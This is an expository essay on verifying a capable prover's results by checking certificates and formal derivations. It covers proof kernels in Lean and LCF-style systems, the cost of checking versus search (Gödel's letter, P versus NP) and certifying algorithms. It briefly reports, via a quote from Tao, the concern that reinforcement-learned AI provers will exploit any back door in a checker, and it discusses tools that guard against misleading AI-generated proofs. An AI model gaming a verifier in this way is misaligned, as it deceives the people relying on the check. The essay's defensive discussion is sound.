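# Checking a Proof Instead of Repeating the Computation: How a Simpler Observer Can Confirm a More Capable System's Result

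## Theories, derivations and the program that checks them

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and decides whether every step follows the rules of a fixed logical system. In *Why not just use Lean?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) recounts that N. G. de Bruijn's AUTOMATH dates from 1968, and that by 1977 Jutting had used it to formalise a whole textbook on the construction of the number systems, up to the complex numbers. By Paulson's account, few mathematicians were impressed as late as 2014. AI systems now produce results that most people who want to rely on them could not have found, and a checker lets those people confirm the results.

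The prover is the capable system that supplies an answer and evidence for it, and nobody has to trust it. The observer is the simpler party, a person or another program, trying to determine whether the answer is correct. In September 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) described two mathematical projects that relied on this kind of checking. OpenAI delivered its results in Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs) that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, working with Levent Alpöge, had Lean-verified proofs for three published results and held back a fourth, on a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, because its Lean verification was unfinished.

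### Three ways to confirm that 8051 is not prime

Suppose a prover claims that 8051 is not prime. The observer could replicate the work by running the same computation again. With trial division, the observer divides 8051 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until one divides it evenly. The first that does is 83, the twenty-third prime, so the observer needs 23 divisions, as many as a prover using the same method. Replication therefore doesn't help an observer too weak to run the original computation, and it repeats any mistake in the method itself.

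The observer could also test a sample of the possible prime divisors. Only one of the 24 primes below the square root of 8051 (about 89.7) divides it. If the prover falsely claimed that 8051 is prime, an observer who tested five of these primes at random would accept the claim with a probability of 19/24, or about 79 percent. Spot checks work well when errors are common, but they are unreliable when the result depends on a single case.

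The prover can instead send a certificate, which is extra data that lets the observer confirm the answer without redoing the work. Here the certificate is the pair of factors 83 and 97, and the observer checks it with one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051. This check would expose a wrong pair however the prover found it, whether by trying primes one after another or by noticing that 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7).

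The general-purpose certificate for most mathematical claims is a derivation. These claims, such as those about all the natural numbers, cannot be confirmed by multiplying a pair of numbers.

### A derivation of 2 + 2 = 4

A theory here is a fixed formal language with a list of axioms and rules of inference. The language determines which strings of symbols count as sentences. An axiom needs no justification, and a rule permits a new sentence once certain others have been written down. A derivation, or formal proof, is a finite list of steps, each of which is an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier steps. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, a history of one family of proof assistants, describes formal proof in nearly the same words. The statement is the exact formal sentence that ends the derivation. People do mix up the statement and its proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*,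 a set of guidelines for newcomers, warns that anybody can define and name the statement 2 + 2 = 5 in Lean, and that this does not prove it.

A very small theory is enough to prove the correct version. Its language has the symbol 0, the symbol S for "the number after", the signs + and =, and variables. The number 2 is S(S(0)), or SS0 for short, and 4 is SSSS0. There are two axioms, a + 0 = a and a + S(b) = S(a + b), and two rules:

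- *Instantiate*: take an earlier line and put given terms in place of its variables, everywhere they occur.
- *Replace*: take an earlier line of the form s = t, and in the right-hand side of another earlier line put t in place of s.

The derivation then has seven lines.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + 0 = a | first axiom |
| 2 | a + S(b) = S(a + b) | second axiom |
| 3 | SS0 + 0 = SS0 | instantiate line 1 with a as SS0 |
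| 4 | SS0 + S0 = S(SS0 + 0) | instantiate line 2 with a as SS0, b as 0 |
| 5 | SS0 + S0 = SSS0 | replace in line 4, using line 3 |
| 6 | SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) | instantiate line 2 with a as SS0, b as S0 |
| 7 | SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0 | replace in line 6, using line 5 |

A checker works down the table line by line. It compares lines 1 and 2 with the list of axioms, symbol by symbol. The reason given for line 3 specifies which line to use and which term to substitute for a, so the checker makes the substitution and compares the result with line 3. At line 5 it takes the left side of line 3, SS0 + 0, finds that expression inside S(SS0 + 0), replaces it with SS0 and gets SSS0, which matches. It checks line 7 the same way. If line 7 contained SSSSS0 instead, the replacement would still give SSSS0, and the checker would reject the derivation because the two don't match.

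The checker never chooses anything. The prover had to pick, from the infinitely many instances of the second axiom, the two that lead to 2 + 2 = 4. It made those choices before the checker started, and the reasons column records them. The checker's procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode.

```
check(theory, derivation, statement):
    accepted = empty list
    for each line in derivation:
        if line.reason is "axiom":
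            ok = (line.formula is in theory.axioms)
        else:
            premises = the accepted lines that line.reason cites
            result = apply the cited rule to premises
            ok = (result equals line.formula)
        if not ok: return REJECT     # also if a cited line is missing
        add line.formula to accepted
    if the last accepted formula equals statement: return ACCEPT
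    return REJECT
```

The comparison at the end is easy to overlook. Without it a prover could send a flawless derivation of some other, easier sentence.

Working checkers look much like this. Davis (2007), in *A Trustworthy, Extensible Theorem Prover*, describes one written in under 1,000 lines of Lisp. Each proof step has a method (the name of the rule), a conclusion, a list of subproofs and, where the rule needs them, extras. The program has one short function per rule. The function for instantiation, for example, checks that the method is "instantiation", that there is exactly one subproof, that the extras contain a list of substitutions, and that applying those substitutions to the subproof's conclusion gives the step's conclusion. Another function selects the right check by the method's name, and the program runs this function on every step in the proof.

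The observer has to understand one short program instead of every long proof it meets. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) bases its account of belief in formal proofs on this substitution. Pollack points out that such a checker needs no heuristics or search, even if the prover used plenty of both, so a reader can come to believe in it by reading it. This argument depends on the checker being short. J Moore, who helped build the early theorem prover NQTHM, remarked, as Pollack reports, that for years anyone who wanted to believe everything NQTHM had checked would have done better to read all the proofs, because the program was longer than the proofs.

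Pollack was answering a well-known 1979 criticism of machine-checked proofs by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem gradually, as colleagues read it, use it and fail to refute it, whereas one can only believe a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all. Pollack agreed that mathematicians come to trust theorems this way but denied that machine-checked proofs are different, because a community can also test a formal proof when strangers run it through their own checkers.

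A checker is *sound* if it never accepts evidence for a false claim, or does so only with a small, stated probability. It is *complete* if it accepts all valid evidence. The claim being checked is only that a given statement has a derivation in a given theory; whether to believe the theory's axioms is a separate question. A checker needs both properties, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Soundness is more urgent, because an unsound checker misleads the observer, while an incomplete one wastes the prover's effort. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs rival Lean checkers on a common set of tests, ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accepted, then by how many valid ones they rejected, and then by speed.

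### The kernel and everything outside it

Nobody wants to write real mathematics in steps as small as the seven above. In Davis's system, a derivation of "if x and y differ, then z differs from x or from y" fills a page. Proof assistants deal with this by putting a large, convenient front end before a small kernel. Nobody needs to trust the front end, because the kernel checks every step.

In Lean, the user writes tactics, which are short commands that, for example, split a goal into cases or simplify an expression. Each tactic is a program that searches for a piece of the proof. Lean then translates whatever the user and the tactics produce into a core language far simpler than the one the user writes in. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* calls this stage elaboration and credits it with keeping the kernel very small. The result is a proof object, a complete derivation in the core language,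 which the kernel checks in full. The manual of Rocq (formerly Coq), another widely used proof assistant, describes the same division of labour.

An AI system plays the same role as a tactic. Freer and Subramanian (2026) write in *Lean*, notes from a course at MIT, that search may come from a human, a tactic or an AI, and can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable as long as the kernel accepts the result. De Moura describes in a set of slides how he gave the AI agent Claude Code a definition of prime numbers and the statement that there are infinitely many of them, with no library to draw on. The agent defined the factorial function, proved the lemmas it needed and completed Euclid's argument. The kernel checked every step, and anyone can replay the proof without an AI.

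Bugs in the search can therefore do little harm, and the developer ammkrn says in *What is the kernel?* that one can ignore them and rely on the kernel alone. This holds only if the program sends everything through the kernel at the end. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, the documentation of a small teaching prover for arithmetic, describes a sibling program that failed to do this. Four defects combined to make that program announce a finished proof of Peirce's law, a principle of classical logic, when no valid proof had gone through. The underlying fault was that the program treated the tactic layer's report of success as final. Peano Lab now stores the user's original goal separately and passes it, with the finished proof object, to a 234-line checker. Its tests include forged proofs of 0 = S(0) and attempts to swap the goal for an easier one.

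Lean's kernel is much larger, at about 8,000 lines of C++ according to Freer and Subramanian. The library it checks, Mathlib, is community-reviewed and had 266,437 theorems in March 2026. Mathlib's theory adds three standard axioms to Lean's built-in rules, and a single command lists the axioms that any given theorem uses. That list will include any false axiom that a prover has slipped into the proof, as well as Lean's placeholder for missing proofs if the prover used it to hide a gap.

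Lean can also export the proof object to a file that independent software can check. *Export format*, by ammkrn, explains that the observer need not trust the exporter either, because the outside checker displays the statements it has checked and the observer reads them. Several such checkers exist, including Nanoda, which is written in Rust, and the one described in *Lean4Lean* (2024), a complete reimplementation of the kernel in Lean's own language. Lean's manual recommends a tool named comparator for proofs from a source that might try to mislead, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. According to Lean's description of the tool, comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it, and replays the export in the kernel outside the sandbox. It also makes the last comparison in the pseudocode, checking the proved statement against a copy that the observer supplied.

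No kernel can check whether the statement is the one people had in mind. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) leaves that check to the human.

### Why having a type amounts to proving a statement

The kernels of Lean and Rocq are type checkers, and they check a derivation by checking its type. In programming, a type records what kind of value an expression has. The expression 3 has the type "natural number", and a function that doubles numbers has the type "natural number → natural number". Compilers check types mechanically. In Lean, each statement P is a type whose values are the proofs of P, so t : P means both "t has type P" and "t proves P".

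This works because the types match what a proof of each kind of statement has to supply. A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof of "B(n) holds for every number n" is a function that takes any number n and returns a proof of B(n).

For the statement "if p and q, then q and p", the proof object is the function that takes a pair h and returns it in reverse order. To check it, the kernel assumes that h has type "p and q" and infers that the second part of h has type q and the first part has type p. From this it infers that the reversed pair has type "q and p", and that the whole function has type "if p and q, then q and p". The kernel accepts the proof because this type matches the statement.

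Each typing rule in this calculation is also a rule of inference. For example, applying a function of type "if p then q" to a value of type p gives a value of type q. This is *modus ponens*, the rule that lets one conclude q from p and "if p then q". A proof object is thus a derivation written as a single expression, and working out its type reconstructs the derivation step by step.

Lean needs no special mechanism for certificates like 83 × 97. To prove that 3 is odd, meaning that 3 = 2k + 1 for some k, the prover supplies the number 1 paired with a proof that 3 = 2 · 1 + 1. De Moura's slides show the same attempt with 2 in place of 1, which Lean rejects. A Lean proof that 8051 is composite could include its two factors in the same way.

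Unlike the pseudocode, Lean's kernel calculates as well as matches. To prove 2 + 2 = 4, a Lean user can write just `rfl`, short for reflexivity, and the kernel unfolds the definition of addition until both sides are the same. This shortens proofs but makes the kernel bigger. Paulson says that testing for this kind of equality is still a heavy computational burden.

### Keep the proof or rub it out

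In the design discussed so far, the proof is an object that somebody can store and send, but in another design, about as old, the proof never exists in that form.

Robin Milner wrote the proof checker LCF (Logic for Computable Functions) at Stanford in 1972. It stored its proofs, which filled the memory of a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to store only the theorems. Gordon, who worked on Edinburgh LCF, compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard rubbing out the early parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

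A program that discards the steps of a proof must still be prevented from producing a "theorem" that nothing supports. Milner's solution was an abstract data type, a kind of value that only a short list of approved functions, the kernel, can create. In the small theory of addition, the type would be *theorem*, and the approved functions would be the two axioms and the two rules, instantiate and replace. To prove 2 + 2 = 4, a tactic has to call those functions in a suitable order, and each call returns a new value of type theorem. The program can then discard lines 1 to 6. A faulty tactic can get stuck or prove something nobody asked for, but it cannot produce 2 + 2 = 5, because the programming language rejects any code outside the kernel that tries to create a theorem directly. Milner designed the language, ML, for this purpose. The proof assistants HOL and Isabelle descend from this design,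 and *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, by Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, credits it with ensuring soundness and removing the need to store proofs.

Lean and Rocq keep proof objects that a small independent program can check, a property called the de Bruijn criterion. Paulson (2022), who opposes this design, compares what it and the LCF architecture require a sceptic to trust in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. Sceptics can write their own checker for a system that meets the de Bruijn criterion, so they need to trust only that program and the logic. An LCF system produces no certificate, so they must trust the kernel that carried out the proof.

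Paulson, who developed Isabelle, thinks proof objects are a mistake. In *Why don't you use dependent types?* (2025) he calls them "completely unnecessary and a huge waste of space", since the abstract type of theorems already guarantees that only legitimate steps take place. Lean and Rocq also treat all proofs of the same statement as equal, so he thinks tens of megabytes are taken up by terms that denote nothing. He returned to the subject in July 2026, in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, after a bug in Lean's kernel had let through a bogus refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in arithmetic. Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the bogus proof too. Paulson knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He likens stored proofs to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down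 that the spare does not start either. He also criticizes the logics that come with proof objects for putting too much into the kernel, whereas HOL and Isabelle derive the same facilities outside the kernel from a few axioms.

De Moura argues that people can check a Lean proof without trusting Lean's developers. "You don't need to trust me or my automation", he writes in his slides. They need to trust only the small kernel, and if they doubt it, they can export the proof and build another kernel. According to slides that Lean (2026) published in June, which list kernels in C++, Rust and Lean, disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that none would catch alone. De Moura also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on the danger that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever gets accepted, will find any back door that exists. When such a system writes the proof, a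 second checker by a different programmer is worth the extra disk space.

The complaint about size has merit. Davis's proof that one trivial addition to his checker was safe took up nearly 2 GB with its supporting lemmas. But a proof's size depends greatly on how carefully it is generated. An early version of one of his tools needed 790 million memory cells to prove that the Fibonacci function gives 2 at 2, and a revised version needed 35,000. Paulson's point about independent checkers is harder to dismiss, and the Collatz episode supports it. However, his point concerns whether a second checker catches the first one's mistakes, and an observer may want a proof object simply to avoid having to run and trust the prover's software.

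The designs are also more similar than they seem from the argument. An LCF kernel never builds a proof object, but it could, because every step passes through one small section of code. In *Memories* (2022), Paulson repeats Talia Ringer's phrase for this, "ephemeral proof objects". Pollack had already recommended writing the independent checker in the LCF style, so that only a few of its lines are critical. An observer with a trusted copy of Isabelle can also run the prover's script, which is a list of tactic calls. The abstract type protects the observer from bad tactics as it does any other user, but running the script repeats any search it calls for.

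## Why checking a derivation costs less than finding one

A stored derivation lets the observer skip the prover's search. How much that saves depends on what the observer would otherwise have had to work out. Three questions are easy to run together here:

- *Checking*: is this string of symbols a derivation of this statement?
- *Bounded search*: does this statement have a derivation of at most n symbols?
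- *Provability*: does this statement have a derivation of any length?

Checking is easy, bounded search is probably hard, and no algorithm can settle provability in general.

Checking a derivation is easy because each line takes little work. In a calculus like the small theory of addition, a derivation of n symbols has at most n lines. For each line, the checker reads that line and the one or two earlier lines it cites, none of them longer than n symbols, and stops at the first mismatch. The check therefore takes at most a small multiple of n² elementary steps. Computer scientists call a running time *polynomial* when it stays below some fixed power of the input's length, and they use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives every sentence and every derivation a code number. Whether one number codes a derivation of the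 sentence coded by another is then computable. A sentence is provable if some number codes a derivation of it, and the hard part is finding that number.

Suppose a derivation has 30 steps and the prover can choose among 10 legal moves at each step. The checker only has to examine those 30 steps, but the prover could have to search through 10³⁰ possible sequences to find them. A machine that tried a billion sequences per second would need about 32 trillion years to try them all, over 2,000 times the age of the universe.

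A good prover does not search blindly, so the comparison is a little unfair. If experience narrows the ten moves to two at each step, 2³⁰ sequences remain, about 1.07 billion, and the same machine gets through them in roughly a second. The 10³⁰ figure is therefore the number of sequences a very bad method would try, and we can't infer from it how much work the best method would take.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

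On 20 March 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about how quickly a machine can search for a proof. Gödel (1956) noted that one can easily build a machine that decides, for any formula F of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists") and any number n, whether F has a proof of n symbols. Let ψ(F, n) be the number of steps the machine needs, and let φ(n) be the largest value of ψ(F, n) over all formulas F. Gödel asked how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine.

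If φ(n) grew only like k · n or k · n², for some constant k, a machine could take over all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from setting up the axioms. The mathematician could choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. Gödel considered such slow growth quite possible, because the only lower bound he could see how to get was φ(n) ≥ k · n, and because slow growth would merely mean cutting N trials down to about log N steps, or (log N)². In the 30-step example, N is 10³⁰ and log₁₀ N is 30. Gödel knew of other finite problems with reductions that large, and he wondered whether testing a number for primality was one of them. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena showed that it was, by finding a primality test that runs in polynomial time.

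The letter came to light only around 1989. By then computer scientists had been working on the same problem for almost two decades under the name P versus NP. Urquhart suggests in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that Gödel's question can be seen as the first formulation of that problem.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. A problem is in NP if there are a polynomial-time checker V and a polynomial p such that, for every input x, the answer is yes exactly when V accepts the pair (x, w) for some string w, called a certificate, of length at most p(length of x). If the question is whether 8051 is composite, w can be the factors 83 and 97.

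Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A list of 300 names is a certificate, and checking it means looking up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a list significantly faster than trying every group of 300. The definition requires a certificate only when the answer is yes, so a prover may have no short way to convince anyone that Facebook contains no such group.

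Bounded search is in NP, with the derivation as the certificate, provided the input gives the length bound n in unary, as a row of n strokes. In decimal, one million takes only seven digits, and a checker limited to time polynomial in the input's length would not have time to read a derivation of a million symbols.

Buss (1995) proved in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* that searching for a derivation of bounded length is also NP-complete, even for propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no "for all". Every problem in NP can therefore be translated into this search in polynomial time, so a fast general method for finding short derivations would also find groups of mutual friends and the shortest route for a travelling salesman.

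Even if the method only answered yes or no, one could use it to find a derivation. One would ask whether a derivation of at most n symbols begins with a given symbol, try each symbol until the answer is yes, then keep that symbol and move to the next position. These questions are also in NP, so one can translate them into bounded search. Finding a derivation of 1,000 symbols in a language with 50 symbols would take at most 50,000 questions.

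### How much of the gap is proved

Checking provably takes polynomial time, but the claim that bounded search takes longer than polynomial time is a conjecture, equivalent to P ≠ NP. Without that assumption, only very weak results about bounded search have been proved. Buss proved Gödel's lower bound, first presenting the result in 1992, 36 years after the letter. He showed that no ordinary algorithm can decide bounded search in time that grows more slowly than n. But a checker also needs about n steps just to read a derivation of n symbols. So nobody has proved that finding a derivation of a given length takes much longer, in general, than reading one.

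P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He is confident that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". His reason is that a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good way to show this.

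Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, also believes that P ≠ NP, and put his confidence at 96 percent in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The next day he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof was not far off, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). Such predictions have been unreliable recently. Fortnow admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that in 2022 he failed to imagine that within five years AI models would be finding proofs as well as filling in the details of his own.

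Aaronson's figure had moved twice that autumn. It fell from 97 to 95 percent when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent from a multiple of n to a multiple of n · log log n / √(log n).

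One consequence, which Bernardo Subercaseaux pointed out, applies to certificates of every kind. If a checker can confirm yes answers in T steps given a certificate, trying every certificate could take a number of steps exponential in T. There is now always a method whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than T, which makes it faster than blind search, at least for large enough inputs.

However, no computer could store an input that is "large enough". In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the original paper's parameters that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. For the travelling salesman problem, the algorithm gives nothing new even in theory, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

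Aaronson went back up to 96 percent on 24 November, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP about computing polynomials using only addition and multiplication. The proofs show that one polynomial, the permanent of an n × n matrix, needs more than polynomially many of these operations. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow calls the result the field's most important of the year but says that it leaves P versus NP far out of reach, since computation restricted to addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary computation.

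Resolving P versus NP might change little for somebody with a particular statement to prove. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. Or P could differ from NP while existing solvers work well on the cases people care about, because NP-completeness concerns the worst cases. The observer also doesn't rely on P differing from NP. If somebody found a fast algorithm for bounded search, checking would take as little computation as before, and the observer would have less need of a prover.

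In practice, a proof can be much harder to find than to check. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that had troubled number theorists for decades, do not exist. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), reports that the original proof was 8 pages long and that Ben Green of Oxford shortened it to 5, which an expert can read in a few hours. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman thought the existence of such proofs strongly suggested that P ≠ NP. That seems too strong, because P versus NP is about how the amount of computation grows across infinitely many cases, and a short proof that people missed for decades may only show that they had been trying the wrong approaches.

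### No formula limits the length of a proof

Unlike a bounded search, a search for a derivation of any length has no limit on how far to look. A program can go through all strings in order of length and run the checker on each one. If the statement has a derivation, the program will eventually reach it. If not, the program runs forever, and no one can tell from how long it has run that it will never stop. Logicians call a problem like this *semi-decidable*.

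Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is "no general process for determining whether a given formula" of first-order logic is provable (reprinted in *godels lost letter*, 2009), so no program, however clever, can do this for every formula. The same is true of any consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic. The reason is easiest to see for a theory that proves a program halts only if it really does. If a program halts, a derivation can record its run step by step, so the theory proves that it halts. A method for deciding provability would therefore decide which programs halt, and Turing showed that no method can do that.

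Therefore, no computable function of a statement's length limits the length of its shortest derivation. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every provable statement of m symbols had a derivation of at most f(m) symbols. To test whether a statement is provable, one could compute f(m), run the checker on every string up to that length, and answer no if none passed. This procedure would always finish, so it would decide provability, which is impossible.

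There is still a limit on how long the shortest derivation of a provable statement of m symbols can be, because there are only finitely many such statements. Lacerda (2014), in *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*, expresses a limit of this sort using the Busy Beaver function, which is roughly the longest time that a halting program of a given size can run. No program can compute this function.

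A check that takes time polynomial in the length of the derivation can therefore still take too long for the observer. For any computable function, such as 2^(2^m), some provable statements of length m have no derivation shorter than the function's value. Even a prover that had correctly determined such a statement to be true could not give the observer a derivation short enough to read, at least within that theory.

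So far, length has meant the number of symbols in a proof. Mathematicians more often count lines, but Buss (1991), in *The undecidability of k-provability*, showed that for one standard calculus no algorithm can decide whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines. An algorithm can check every string of n symbols because there are finitely many, but a line can be any length, so a limit on lines leaves infinitely many candidates.

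### Stronger axioms can make proofs shorter

The qualification "within that theory" matters because a statement with only enormous derivations in one theory may have a short one in another. Gödel published a theorem about this in 1936, in a short paper that Buss (2021) identifies in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* as the first study of proof length. The theorem concerns a sequence of theories that starts with one about numbers, then adds sets of numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. For any theory in the sequence and any computable function f, however fast it grows, infinitely many statements provable in that theory need more than f(l) steps there, where l is the number of steps that suffice in the next theory.

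In 1971, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published an argument that uses the same reasoning as the one about f above and gives a similar result for length measured in symbols. Let T be a theory that contains arithmetic, A a sentence with no derivation in T, and T + A the theory T with A added as an axiom.

For any sentence B, the statement "A or B" has a derivation in T + A that is hardly longer than B itself, because it follows directly from the axiom A. In T alone, "A or B" is provable exactly when B is provable from T together with "not A". Suppose that moving from T + A back to T never lengthened derivations by more than some computable function. One could then decide whether B is provable from T and "not A" by searching every string up to the resulting length limit for a derivation of "A or B" in T. But T with "not A" is a consistent theory containing arithmetic, so no procedure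 can decide this, and no such computable function exists.

One natural choice of A is the sentence "T is consistent". If T is consistent, this sentence has no derivation in T, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A immediately implies that no derivation of 0 = 1 in T has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. T also proves this statement, since it concerns only finitely many strings, but the derivation in T would be far too long for anybody to write down.

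The drawback of the shorter proof is that the observer has to believe A. Someone who already accepts T will probably accept that T is consistent. Much stronger axioms can also shorten proofs, but it is less clear that a shorter proof is worth assuming them.

### When the checker has to do the computation anyway

A derivation can also be long because nobody found a better method than carrying out a computation and recording it. For example, trial division proves that 8053 is prime by dividing it by the 24 primes below its square root and getting a nonzero remainder each time. A derivation that records these divisions has 24 entries like 8053 = 83 × 97 + 2, and the observer has to check every one, which takes about as much work as repeating the computation.

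The same is true in the small theory of addition, where the derivation gets longer as the calculation does. Deriving 2 + 2 = 4 took seven lines. Adding a number n to 2 by the same method takes 2n + 3 lines, so adding a million takes 2,000,003.

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes 999,999 additions. A short proof by induction shows that the sum of the first n whole numbers is n(n + 1)/2, which gives 500,000,500,000 after one addition, one multiplication and one division by 2. The derivation saves work because it proves a formula that makes the long calculation unnecessary.

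Some short derivations take a long time to check because the kernel, like Lean's, performs calculations as part of checking. The estimate of n² steps does not cover these calculations. If a program returns "yes" after ten billion steps, a Lean user may be able to prove this with `rfl` alone, but the observer's computer must still run all ten billion steps.

Calculating in the kernel also means the observer must trust more code. Lean's kernel, for example, handles large numbers with a "bignum" library, which is ordinary code for arithmetic on integers of any size, instead of counting up to them one at a time. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, lists this library among the places that might still contain bugs.

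### What checking costs in practice

For most mathematics, checking is fast. De Moura reports that con-leche, one of the kernels that now come with Lean, rechecks an export of all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Mathlib took a large community years to write. It has 2.5 million lines of code, so that is about 25,000 lines per second.

When checking is this fast, even an unreliable prover is useful. *Automation and Validation* points out that an AI that is right 90 percent of the time could be very valuable to anyone who can identify the other 10 percent. With formal proofs, the prover could be useful even at a far lower success rate. If one attempt in a thousand works and each check takes a second, the observer needs, on average, less than 17 minutes of computer time per correct proof, not counting the time the prover takes to produce the attempts.

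The largest AI-generated proofs are harder to check. Anthropic's formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the company asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard describes putting the code in a sandbox, in case it did something harmful, and trying to compile it. His machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled on that.

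Compiling takes more work than rechecking an export, because Lean has to translate the source code and run all the tactics again, including any searches. Still, an observer can lack the computing power even to check a proof. Buzzard, a mathematician with an ordinary computer, had to borrow hardware from the organisation whose claim he was examining.

Other projects are larger still. The last column of this table estimates how long con-leche would take to recheck each project, assuming it processes lines of code at the same rate as on Mathlib. The times are rough because lines of source code are a crude measure of a kernel's work.

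| Development | Lines of code | Time at Mathlib's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | 100 seconds (measured) |
| Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library | over 3 million | 2 minutes |
| Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 9 minutes |
| Proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem | over 50 million | 33 minutes |
| Proposed libraries | over 1 billion | 11 hours |

None of these times is alarming, and a library needs a full check much less often than people use it. But de Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to developments of this size. He wants a binary export format, which should make the files smaller and quicker to read, and incremental checking, so that an outside checker need not start again whenever somebody adds to the library. A kernel has to go through every step, unlike protocols in which a checker reads only a few randomly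 chosen parts of the evidence, and AI systems can now write steps faster than anyone had planned for.

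## Certificates for the answers of ordinary programs

Most programs that people rely on, such as route planners, return an answer without a derivation. Writing a Lean proof for every answer would be laborious, and a few extra numbers are often enough to confirm it. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) call a program *certifying* if it returns a witness with each answer. A witness is a certificate that comes with a short theorem explaining why it proves the answer correct. Users have to understand that theorem and trust a small checker, but they don't need to know how the program works.

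### The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198

Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides both 252 and 198 by repeated division with remainder:

- 252 = 1 × 198 + 54
- 198 = 3 × 54 + 36
- 54 = 1 × 36 + 18
- 36 = 2 × 18 + 0

The last nonzero remainder, 18, is the answer. A user who receives only the number 18 can easily confirm that it divides both 252 and 198, but some larger number might divide them too. An extended version of the algorithm therefore also expresses each remainder in terms of the two original numbers:

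- 54 = 252 − 198
- 36 = 198 − 3 × 54 = 4 × 198 − 3 × 252
- 18 = 54 − 36 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198

The program returns 18 with the witness 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 252 = 14 × 18, that 198 = 11 × 18, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1008 − 990 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 and 5 × 198, so it divides their difference, which is 18. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 18.

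Both parts of the check are necessary. The number 9 divides 252 and 198, but it has no witness, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. The number 36 passes the witness test, since 36 = 8 × 252 − 10 × 198, but it does not divide 198.

### What counts as a witness

In general, the program takes an input x and returns an answer y and a witness w. The checker tests some condition W(x, y, w), and by the theorem, y is a correct answer for x whenever that condition holds. McConnell and colleagues require that the condition be easy to test and the theorem easy to prove. Without the second requirement, the witness could be a record of the program's whole computation. A checker could confirm that the record was genuine, but the user would still need a proof that the program was correct to conclude that the answer was right.

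Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to this idea through a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. In 1991 they added a program that decides whether a graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) is planar, meaning one can draw it on a page with no lines crossing. The underlying algorithm was correct and well known. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They needed some days to find the mistake in their code.

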